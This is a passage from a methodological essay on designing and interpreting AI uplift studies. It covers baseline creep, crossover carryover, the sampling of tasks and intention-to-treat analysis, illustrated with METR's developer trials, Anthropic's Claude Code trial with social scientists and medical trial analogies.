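AI risk poses an analogous problem in reverse, because the worry is that each model is slightly more capable than the last. Suppose a developer takes a closer look at any model that raises novices' pass rate on a dangerous task by at least 5 points over its predecessor. Five releases each add 4 points, so none reaches the threshold, but together they raise the pass rate from 40% to 60%. If the developer had compared every release with the starting point, it would have taken a closer look at the second, which was 8 points higher.

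Upward creep is also much easier to miss than biocreep. In a non-inferiority trial, the manufacturer has to prove that the drug is good enough, whereas in an ordinary uplift study the researchers have to prove that the model is dangerous, so the model tends to pass if the study is imprecise. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect a 4-point rise only about 9% of the time, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift over the previous model" five times in a row. Equivalence tests can put the burden of proof on the developer instead.

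Expert D, another practitioner in the RAND interviews, called this kind of drift a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. As freely available models improve, each new model adds less to what people already have, and a series of small increments can hide a large change in what people can do. D's worry is about what Paskov and colleagues call the baseline, the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. They distinguish it from the control condition, which is the comparison group inside one study.

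A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help, for example, refers to the tools available in 2021. But no one can recruit participants from 2021, and an old baseline becomes a poor guide to what a new release adds. It is better to use two control groups, one with the previous model and one with a fixed set of older tools, to measure both the effect of the new release and the combined effect of all the releases so far. This costs more, and the second group will get harder to fill as fewer people agree to work without AI.

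### Comparing one model with another

Some researchers now give everyone a model instead of looking for people without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model extra training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

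Holding the task constant avoids a problem with workplace studies, where people may save their hardest jobs for the strongest model and make it look worse than it is. But the result comes from a single task whose outcome is unusually easy to measure, because anyone can check how long a script takes to run. METR published the result as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less reviewed than its other research.

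The 1.8 is also a ratio of times, which can be large even when the difference in quality is small. Suppose both groups halve the script's running time in four hours and then make little further progress. If the weaker model's users take eight hours in total to reach a 52% reduction, and the stronger model's users take just over four, the speed-up is nearly 2 but the practical gain is 2 percentage points. Such a study should therefore report both the time taken to reach a given result and the final results.

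There is also evidence on model upgrades from ordinary work. Fable 5 had scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known coding benchmark. It had been out for only three days when a US export control directive suspended it in June 2026, and most of its users went back to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured the share of their proposed code changes that entered a project within seven days. It compared how this share changed as Fable 5 came and went with how it changed among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

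This probably doesn't contradict METR's pilot. About 93% of the developers' changes were already being accepted before Fable 5 existed, so no model could have raised the acceptance rate by much more than 7 points. In a sample that Hua examined, 95% of the changes were accepted by the same person who wrote them, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of these developers' changes named it. Hua also used a newer comparator than METR did. The study is good evidence that a higher benchmark score needn't change the acceptance rate, but it provides little evidence about how much the developers achieved.

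Neither comparison can show how much AI helps relative to no AI. METR's first study of experienced open-source developers, which used tools from early 2025, found that AI made their tasks take about 20% longer. If Opus 4.6 had the same effect on the pilot's task, people with Fable 5 would be 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5 times as fast as people with no AI. The pilot's result is also consistent with Opus 4.6 doubling people's speed, which would make the figure 3.6.

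If no trial has compared a newer model with no AI, researchers can estimate its effect by combining two trials, which medical statisticians call an indirect comparison. If an older model added 12 points over no AI in one trial, and a newer model added 4 points over the older one in a later trial, the estimated total is 16. This estimate is valid only if the older model would still add 12 points for the people, tasks and period of the second trial. Users who have had a year of practice with the older model may get more from it than the first trial's participants did, in which case 16 is too low.

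Comparing a newer model with an older one is appropriate for a company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade. It is also the right way to measure the extra risk from one release, provided that the older model would remain available. The result is misleading if it is quoted as the effect of AI.

### AI working alone

A study can also include a third arm, in which the AI does the task alone. Researchers can then distinguish two results that people often confuse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for cases in which a person with AI does better than a person alone, and "synergy" for cases in which the pair also does better than the AI alone. An uplift study normally measures only augmentation.

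People with AI can do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69% and the AI alone 73%. The uplift over people alone is 14 percentage points, but the AI was 4 points more accurate without them.

That example comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of many others. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI than LLMs, and measured differences in standard deviations in order to pool accuracy, speed and other outcomes. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the decisive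 factor as which of the two is stronger. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were stronger than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

One explanation is that people need to know when to overrule the AI, and someone who is worse at the task is usually worse at judging that too.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) shows what a study can miss without a third arm in which the AI works alone. The researchers randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference materials or those materials plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to +8). The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt they had prepared, and it scored 16 points higher than the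 physicians who worked without it. This suggests that GPT-4 was good at diagnosing these cases but the physicians got little of the benefit, perhaps because they didn't know how to prompt it or didn't believe its answers. Without the third arm, readers could have concluded that GPT-4 was poor at diagnosis.

Both studies used AI systems that are now far out of date. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a new meta-analysis restricted to generative AI, in which AI agents did the searching and data extraction. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The earlier pattern therefore holds for newer AI systems too. The results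 vary greatly between experiments, though, and combinations did better where people and AI did separate parts of the work.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on less than a tenth of the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues also include only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag well behind the current models. Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" is also slightly biased against the combination. Even if people and AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the researchers will compare the combination with a score that luck has raised. When each score has a standard error of 5 points, this alone creates an apparent loss of nearly 3 points on average.

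Synergy does occur. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. People who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either, with an estimated gain of 24 percentage points over working alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying.

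Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. There, people with AI did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to question the AI may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

The third arm, in which the model works alone, is hard to define because someone still has to write the prompt. In Goh and colleagues' study, researchers who knew how to write prompts wrote the one for GPT-4, and a physician under time pressure might have got less from the same model. A fair report would describe the prompt, the number of attempts and who chose the final answer. Studies of laboratory work with physical equipment often can't include this arm, because a person has to handle the equipment.

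As models improve, comparing AI-assisted people with unassisted people gives increasingly different results from comparing them with the AI alone. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* in October 2026. The study tested generalist physicians and the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study tested the AI alone and physicians without it, so it didn't measure how well physicians would do with MAI-DxO. If the system raised their accuracy on the hard cases from 36% to 70%, an uplift study would find a large gain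 of 34 points, but patients would still get more wrong diagnoses than if the physicians had simply passed on the system's answers.

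## Comparing people with themselves across tasks

In the comparisons so far, different people make up the treatment and control groups, so differences in ability add noise. Researchers can remove much of this noise with a repeated-measures design, in which each person works under both conditions. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial, and psychologists call it a within-subject experiment.

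In the simplest crossover trial, half the patients take drug A and then drug B, and the other half take them in the opposite order. A computer randomly assigns the order. Patients take a break between the two drugs, called a washout, that is long enough for the first drug to leave the body. The researchers compare each patient's result on A with the same patient's result on B, so stable differences between patients, such as age, cancel out.

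A crossover trial needs fewer people the more closely each person's two results correlate. If results vary equally under both conditions and their correlation is r, a crossover trial needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups to reach the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, 50 people who each work twice give as precise an estimate as 200 people who each work once.

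The design suits only some treatments. According to *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (2026), the outcome must be stable or reversible, and researchers must be able to deal with carryover, an effect of the first treatment that persists into the second period. An inhaler that relieves asthma for a few hours meets these conditions, but an operation doesn't, because it can't be undone.

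Uplift studies also have to give each person a different task in each condition, because people solve a task faster the second time. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a typical solution with two programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four sequences, so that each task came first and second equally often, both with and without AI. This is called counterbalancing, and it stops practice, fatigue or a harder task from favouring one condition.

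### What balanced order cannot remove

Suppose the 200 analysts each do two tasks, one with the assistant and one without, and half of them start with the assistant. The assistant raises the pass rate from 40% to 52%, as before. But the analysts who start with it remember a checklist it gave them, which raises their pass rate on the second, unaided task by 8 points.

| | With the assistant | Without it | Difference |
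|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 52% | 40% | 12 points |
| Second task | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Both tasks | 52% | 44% | 8 points |

The study reports an uplift of 8 points although the true effect is 12, and perfectly balanced order didn't help. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the general rule:

average over both periods = true effect + ½ × (carryover from the control condition − carryover from the treatment)

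In the example, the second term is ½ × (0 − 8) = −4 points. Carryover doesn't bias the result if it is equal in both directions. If all the analysts did 8 points better on their second task because they had got used to the format, the measured difference would still be 12. If using the assistant first made people 8 points worse when they later worked without it, the measured difference would be too high, at 16.

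Researchers often test for carryover and, if they find no significant sign of it, use the data from both periods. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe because the test usually has less power to detect carryover than a simple comparison of first-period results has to detect the treatment effect. Their example is a survey experiment on 453 people, in which calling government spending "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" lowered support by 0.28 points on a three-point scale. They then added 0.20 points of carryover to the data for only one order of the two wordings. The test still did not detect carryover, although the addition shifts the estimate by 0.10 points, more than a third of the effect.

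Liu and Zhang nonetheless recommend within-subject designs, because many published conclusions would hold under any plausible carryover. They want researchers to use what is known about the subject to argue that carryover is about equal in both directions, and to report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result. It is much easier to argue that carryover is about equal when the study compares two wordings of a survey question than when it involves an afternoon of using an LLM.

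### Why a washout doesn't work for LLMs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a crossover experiment that closely followed the medical model. Participants looked for faults in one software requirements document with ChatGPT and in another without it, separated by a one-week washout. The study reports that LLMs had a negative effect on this work.

A week is long enough for many drugs to leave the body, but people don't forget everything they learned from a chatbot in that time. A participant who has seen ChatGPT flag a vague requirement may look for vague requirements unaided the following week. This would raise the scores without ChatGPT and make ChatGPT look more harmful than it was.

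Researchers can delete the code and text that participants produced with AI, but participants keep the ideas and habits they gained. They may also lose practice at working without AI. One developer in a later METR study compared coding without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A longer washout period might not help, because participants may keep using AI at home during it.

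Half the people in a crossover trial do their first task with an LLM and their second without it. Any effect of the first task on the second is a nuisance in such a trial, but it can be the main outcome of another study. In the experiment that *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes, participants practised ten fraction problems, some of them with an LLM, and then everyone took a test without it.

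The safest remedy is to analyse only the first period, as an ordinary trial with separate groups, but this gives up the gain in precision. As a compromise, researchers can have everyone do a first task unaided, then randomly give half of them the assistant for the second. Nobody has to go back to working without AI, and the researchers can use the first score to adjust for ability. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, this design needs about 150 people to be as precise as a crossover trial with 50 people and no carryover, or a trial with 200 people in separate groups and no adjustment.

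Researchers can also give each person many tasks and toss a coin before each one to decide whether they can use AI. In a two-period crossover, the second task always follows one done under the other condition. With a coin toss for every task, tasks with and without AI follow the same mixture of aided and unaided tasks on average. A checklist that adds 8 points to whatever comes next then raises scores equally in both conditions, so it cancels out of the comparison. The estimand changes slightly, to the effect of AI on one task for people who use it for about half their work.

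### METR's early-2025 trial

METR used this design to test AI coding tools between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

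Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. (METR randomized 25 early tasks by another method, and excluding them hardly changes the result.) When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

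The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. About 12% of the tasks had no review by the end of the study, so METR filled in the average review-related time for that condition. It then fitted this model:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and e^b − 1 is the percentage change in time. Because the model uses logarithms, it treats AI as changing the time by the same percentage for short and long tasks. The forecast measures the task's difficulty, and developers made it before the coin toss, so the toss can't have influenced it. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, but adjusting for the forecast matters because the tasks randomly assigned to AI also had longer forecasts, 116 minutes against 106.

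After the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives the 95% interval as +2% to +39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
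| Measured | +19% |

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times, and weeks of using it hardly changed their minds. If METR had relied only on their estimates, it would have reported that AI saved 20% of their time.

### Objections to the trial

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten, and they warn that the trial is too small to support strong conclusions about subgroups.

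Inexperience with Cursor does not clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, but a second, who reported after publication having had more than 100 hours, was slower. Together, the two show roughly no effect. Becker and colleagues point out that even a clear speed-up among heavy users would be ambiguous, because those users may have become slower without AI.

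One weakness is that developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI, so they could have kept their most alert hours for the unaided tasks. None reported doing so, but Becker and colleagues can't rule it out. Letting developers choose the order also weakens the protection against carryover, which depends on the order being random. A future trial could randomize the order too, although developers would then be working less naturally.

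Several other objections have better answers:

- *Developers may have misreported their time.* Screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from self-reports on the same tasks.
- *They may have abandoned inconvenient tasks.* Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.
- *They may have ignored the rules.* In the recordings that METR checked, developers used AI in 3 of 54 tasks that prohibited it and didn't use it in about 16% of those that allowed it. This would normally pull the estimate towards zero.
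- *They may have done more work with AI.* They did write 47% more code per forecast hour, though this could be chance (p = 0.16). But developers who said they had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

The small number of developers is a more serious concern. METR calculated its standard error using tasks as the units, and the confidence interval gets somewhat wider if the calculation also accounts for which developers took part. That matters because the lower end is only 2%. But three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two extreme cases didn't produce the result.

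Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the setting limits their conclusion. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large, and the AI of the time was so unreliable that they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. A newcomer to a small project might have gained a lot from the same tools. The 19% slowdown is also out of date. METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, although its late-2025 follow-up was too biased to show by how much. The trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be badly wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

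### Tasks are a sample too

Researchers routinely account for chance in which people took part in a study, but they often forget to do the same for the tasks they chose. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark warned that experimenters were testing people on a short list of words and drawing conclusions about language in general, although their statistics justified generalizing only to other people, not to other words. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny repeated the warning for social psychology, where experimenters often use a few photographs to represent a whole ethnic group.

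Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for the resulting uncertainty. If all participants do the same set of tasks, and each task appears both with and without AI, then

(standard error)² = (spread across people)² / people + (spread across tasks)² / tasks + noise from single attempts

"Spread" here means the standard deviation of AI's effect across people or across tasks. Recruiting more people shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. The standard error from tasks alone is the spread across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

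Suppose AI adds 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks. It might add 27 points on one task and take away 3 on another. With four tasks, the standard error of the average effect is at least 15 / √4 = 7.5 points, however many people take part.

| Tasks | Standard error from tasks alone | 95% interval with unlimited participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points | −17 to +41 |
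| 4 | 7.5 points | −3 to +27 |
| 16 | 3.75 points | +5 to +19 |
| 36 | 2.5 points | +7 to +17 |

These intervals assume that the researchers already know the spread. If they have to estimate it from the four tasks, the interval widens to about −12 to +36. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point effect, they would need about 13 tasks, even with unlimited participants and a known spread.

Ignoring the task term also produces false discoveries. Suppose AI has no effect on average, but its effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. A team tests many people on four tasks, averages each person's scores and calculates a standard error of 2 points. About 61% of such studies would report a significant effect, positive or negative, instead of the intended 5%.

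### Studies with one or a few tasks

A study with a single task can't measure how much the effect varies between tasks, so its margin of error leaves out that uncertainty. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a very basic web server, and those with an AI assistant were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software development and probably resembles a lot of the AI's training data. The 56% may be accurate for that web server and still be a poor guide to programming in general. METR's later pilot with Fable 5 has the same limitation, because everyone worked on one fine-tuning script. Two tasks are only slightly better. If the effect has a spread of 15 points across tasks, the standard error is at least 10.6 points, even with perfect counterbalancing.

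AI's effect seems to vary between tasks. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI didn't slow developers down on the one-third of tasks where they had expected it to help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in the follow-up data, with an estimated speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large time saving.

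Sometimes one task is enough. If a government wants to know whether a chatbot helps novices carry out a particular laboratory procedure, that procedure is the whole population of tasks, and the task term disappears. The researchers can then draw conclusions only about that procedure, not about the effect of AI on laboratory skill in general.

Otherwise, the most efficient solution is to give different people different tasks. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants each respond to 15 items. The study samples 15 items if everyone gets the same ones and 450 if everyone gets different ones. Where that is impractical, three groups of ten people, each with its own 15 items, would cover 45 without extra work for anyone. Uplift tasks can take hours or days, so each person may complete only one or two, which makes it even more wasteful to give everyone the same ones.

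It is hard to write that many tasks and score them on a common scale. METR avoided both problems by using work the developers already had to do and timing it, so 16 developers could supply 246 different tasks. But the formula assumes that researchers draw tasks at random from the kind of work they want to describe. METR had asked for tasks of no more than two hours where possible, and one developer said the tasks came "from the small end" of the usual work. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how AI affects a project that takes a month.

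## Being offered AI versus using it

Researchers can randomly assign people to receive an AI assistant, but they can't make them use it. Some people ignore the assistant they receive, and some in the control group use a chatbot on their phones. An uplift study can therefore have two estimands, the effect of being offered AI and the effect of using it.

Medical researchers usually estimate the effect of being offered a treatment. In an intention-to-treat analysis, they compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the control condition. They include patients who never took a dose, even though the drug can't have helped them, because people who take their medicine differ in other ways from people who don't. Leaving out the patients who didn't take the drug could therefore bias the comparison.

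The best-known demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial in men who had survived a heart attack. Among the men assigned to clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, 15% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, compared with 25% of those who took fewer. This gap is not evidence that clofibrate saved lives, because the placebo group had a similar one: 15% of the regular takers died, compared with 28% of the others. The regular takers were probably healthier or more careful in other ways. When the researchers compared all the men by assigned group, regardless of how many capsules they took, the death rates were almost the same, at 20% with clofibrate and 21% with the placebo.

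The effect of the offer is also the one many decisions depend on, because a doctor can prescribe a drug and an employer can buy licences, but neither can ensure that people use them.

The drawback is that non-compliance usually shrinks the difference between the groups. In most drug trials this errs on the side of caution, because it makes the drug look less useful than it is. But in a study of misuse, underestimating the effect is dangerous, because a model that would greatly help a determined poisoner can look harmless if half the treatment group barely uses it.

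### Dividing by the difference in use

Suppose that 90 of the 100 analysts in the invented trial's treatment group use AI, and that 30 of the 100 controls use it too, against the rules. The pass rates are still 52% and 40%, so the intention-to-treat effect is 12 percentage points. Economists estimate the effect of use by dividing this by the difference in use between the groups:

effect of use = (52 − 40) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 12 / 0.6 = 20 points

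The division makes sense if we sort the analysts by what they would do under each assignment. In each group, 30 would use AI whatever their assignment, 10 would never use it, and 60 would use it only if they were assigned to it. Economists call these 60 people compliers. Researchers can't identify them individually, because an analyst who uses AI after being assigned to it might have used it anyway.

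| Analysts | Number in each group | Passes in the control group | Passes in the treatment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI either way | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Use AI only if assigned to it | 60 | 12 | 24 |
| Never use AI | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 52 |

Assignment makes no difference to people who always or never use AI, so all 12 extra passes come from the 60 compliers. This raises the compliers' pass rate by 20 percentage points.

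Comparing only the people who followed their assignment overstates the effect of AI here. Among the 90 treated analysts who used AI, 48 passed (53%), and among the 70 controls who did not use it, 16 passed (23%). The difference is 30 points, one and a half times the true effect, because analysts who would use AI in either group are unusually strong, and the comparison includes them in the treatment group but leaves them out of the control group.

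The 20 points apply only to compliers. The trial provides no estimate of how much AI helps people who would use it whether or not they were offered it. In a study of misuse, those may be the people who matter, because someone determined to do harm would use AI without being offered it.

Dividing by the difference in use also widens the margin of error. The interval for the effect of the offer runs from about −2 to +26 points, and the interval for the effect of use runs from about −3 to +43. As a rule of thumb, if the groups' rates of use differ by g, a trial measures the effect of use as precisely as one with perfect compliance and g² times as many people. Here g² is 0.36, so the trial of 200 analysts is as precise as one with 72 analysts and perfect compliance.

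Adjusting for actual use makes a harmful effect larger too. The 19% slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial was the effect of being allowed to use AI. METR's recordings suggest that AI use was about 78 percentage points higher when it was allowed, so the slowdown from actual use would be about 25%.

### How LLMs strain the assumptions

The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 that this ratio measures the effect on compliers if assignment is random, affects results only through use, and doesn't discourage anyone from using the treatment.

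*Assignment acts only through use.* A tutorial for the treatment group could break this assumption by teaching analysts how to structure the task, which would help even those who then ignored the assistant. It could also fail if controls make less effort because they are annoyed at missing out. With LLMs, the bigger problem is that treating use as yes or no hides large differences in what people use and how. Suppose the 30 analysts who use AI either way have a free chatbot if they are in the control group and a much better assistant if they are in the treatment group. If the upgrade raises their pass rate by 10 points, they account for 3 of the 12 extra passes, although the difference in use is still 60 points. The compliers account for the other 9, so the effect on them is 9 / 0.6 = 15 points instead of 20.

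*Assignment makes nobody stop using AI.* This assumption may fail if treated participants have to give up their own tools for a study version that records every message and refuses many requests. Suppose that, of every 100 people, assignment leads 70 to start using AI, which raises their chance of passing by 20 points, and leads 10 others to stop using it, which lowers theirs by 40 points. The difference in use is still 60 points, but the treatment group has only 14 − 4 = 10 extra passes per 100 people. The ratio is then about 17 points, which isn't the effect of AI on either set of people. Letting the treatment group use any AI tool makes this problem less likely, but it also makes the treatment less well defined.

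### Anthropic's trial with social scientists

A trial of Claude Code shows how hard it can be to create a large difference in use between groups without forbidding anything. Claude Code is a coding agent, which can write and run code on a user's computer as well as answer questions. In the trial, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave it to 400 randomly chosen social scientists.

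Lyttelton and Wilmers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran the trial with Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic, invited researchers from third-year doctoral students to full professors. Participants had to work with quantitative data and have an empirical paper from the previous six months. The invitation described what Claude Code could do and offered a chance of two free months, with gift cards for those who missed out. The invitation probably attracted people who were already curious about AI. In the study's opening survey, described in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% of respondents had tried AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

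Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that 1,208 participants qualified. The researchers left the 248 who already used coding agents regularly out of the random assignment and followed them separately. Of the other 960, 400 received a subscription worth about $200 over two months, and 560 formed the control group. Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, adds that the treatment group also got a tutorial and that the researchers assigned whole departments instead of individuals. About 80% of each group answered the final survey six months after the start.

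By then, the treatment group reported starting 14% more empirical projects than the control group. Its combined output of working papers and journal submissions was 3.5% higher, with a 95% interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. Six months is a short time to start and finish a paper, and coding often wasn't what held researchers back. Among those who didn't use coding agents, 56% called getting data a moderate or major constraint, and 34% said the same of cleaning data and coding.

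None of the 960 participants regularly used coding agents at the start. After six months, according to 송, 46% of the treatment group, who got the tool free, were regular users of a coding agent. So were 27% of the control group, who had to find one for themselves. Nobody had asked the controls not to use one, and the invitation may even have given some of them the idea.

AI use differed by only 19 percentage points between the groups, so the result on papers is almost uninformative about the effect of use. Dividing the 3.5% increase by 0.19 gives an estimated effect of 18%, with an interval from −34% to +76% of the control group's average output. By the g² rule, the 960 researchers provide about as much precision as 35 would with perfect compliance.

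The groups' use may have differed by more than 19 points over the whole six months. Treated researchers probably used Claude Code more while it was free, and the survey counted people as regular users only if they used a command-line agent more than once a week. Dividing the 14% rise in projects by 0.19 would imply that regular use led people to start 74% more projects, which is hard to believe. If use had differed by 50 points on average, the interval for papers would run from −13% to +29%, which is still wide.

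The trial's own estimate of the effect of use is based on hours of use rather than the number of users. 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that access raised use by about 0.9 hours a day, and that the researchers estimated that 3 extra hours a day led to about one more project in six months. This implies that the offer produced about 0.3 extra projects per person. Counting hours accounts for people who moved from light to heavy use, but the estimate still assumes that the tutorial helped only by getting people to use Claude Code more.

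The 248 existing users started 24% more projects than the control group and submitted or posted 27% more papers. Like the men who took their capsules, they had selected themselves, and Faisal reports that the researchers attributed the difference to selection. That is a sensible default, but the trial can't show how much of the 27% is due to selection. Both of the intervals calculated above for the effect of regular use include 27%. The trial measured the effect of a two-month gift well, but its estimate of 3.5% is a poor guide to what a committed user gains.

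Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It donated the accounts, Massenkoff works there, and Wilmers took a paid position at the company during the study. But the researchers registered their outcomes in advance, and the finding on papers does little to promote the company.

### When people refuse to work without AI

Forbidding AI in the control condition widens the difference in AI use between conditions, but then some people won't take part. This happened in METR's late-2025 follow-up, when more developers were using coding agents. As in the original trial, developers chose their own tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom were in the original trial.

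| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, partly because developers who refused to work without AI never joined. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

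Economists call this selection on gains. People decide whether to take part, and with which tasks, partly according to how much they expect to gain from the treatment. METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, and a simple model shows why that could matter. Imagine a developer whose time is worth $100 an hour. A task takes a hours with AI and n hours without it. Outside the study, the developer would use AI, so the task would cost 100 × a dollars of time. Inside the study, each hour costs the developer $50 after pay, and the task is equally likely to take a or n hours. Submitting it is worthwhile only if

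50 × (a + n) / 2 < 100 × a, which simplifies to n < 3a

This developer would submit a task that takes 3 hours with AI and 4 without, but a task that AI would make more than three times as fast would never enter the study. At $150 an hour, the developer would submit both, because each extra hour would earn more than it cost.

Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70% of the developer's tasks, and 80% of the time on the other 30%. The average saving is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%. At $50 an hour, the developer submits only the first kind of task, so the study finds a saving of 10%. This is correct for the tasks in the study, because they were randomly assigned, but it underestimates the saving across all the developer's work.

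The bias is downward only if developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most. They were badly wrong about the average effect in early 2025, but they could still have been right about which tasks would gain more than others. TFD found a larger speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving, but this is only weak evidence that they can tell. TFD gave no margin of error, and it defined a large saving as at least an hour partly because higher cut-offs tended to give larger differences. TFD also made a rough guess that the speed-up would be 20% without selection, assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data. But missing tasks could be much more extreme than any in the data, like the one that would take 2 hours with AI instead of 20 without it.

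Some developers also left tasks unfinished after those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of his or her no-AI tasks. This is worse than keeping tasks out in advance, because the remaining tasks in the two conditions may no longer be alike. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the ones they finish will make working without AI look faster than it is. An intention-to-treat analysis can't fix this, because it needs a result for every randomly assigned task.

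All these biases probably shift the estimate in the same direction. The lower pay could also have driven away the busiest developers, for example, who may gain more or less from AI than average. METR also had trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up.

### Bringing back the missing comparison

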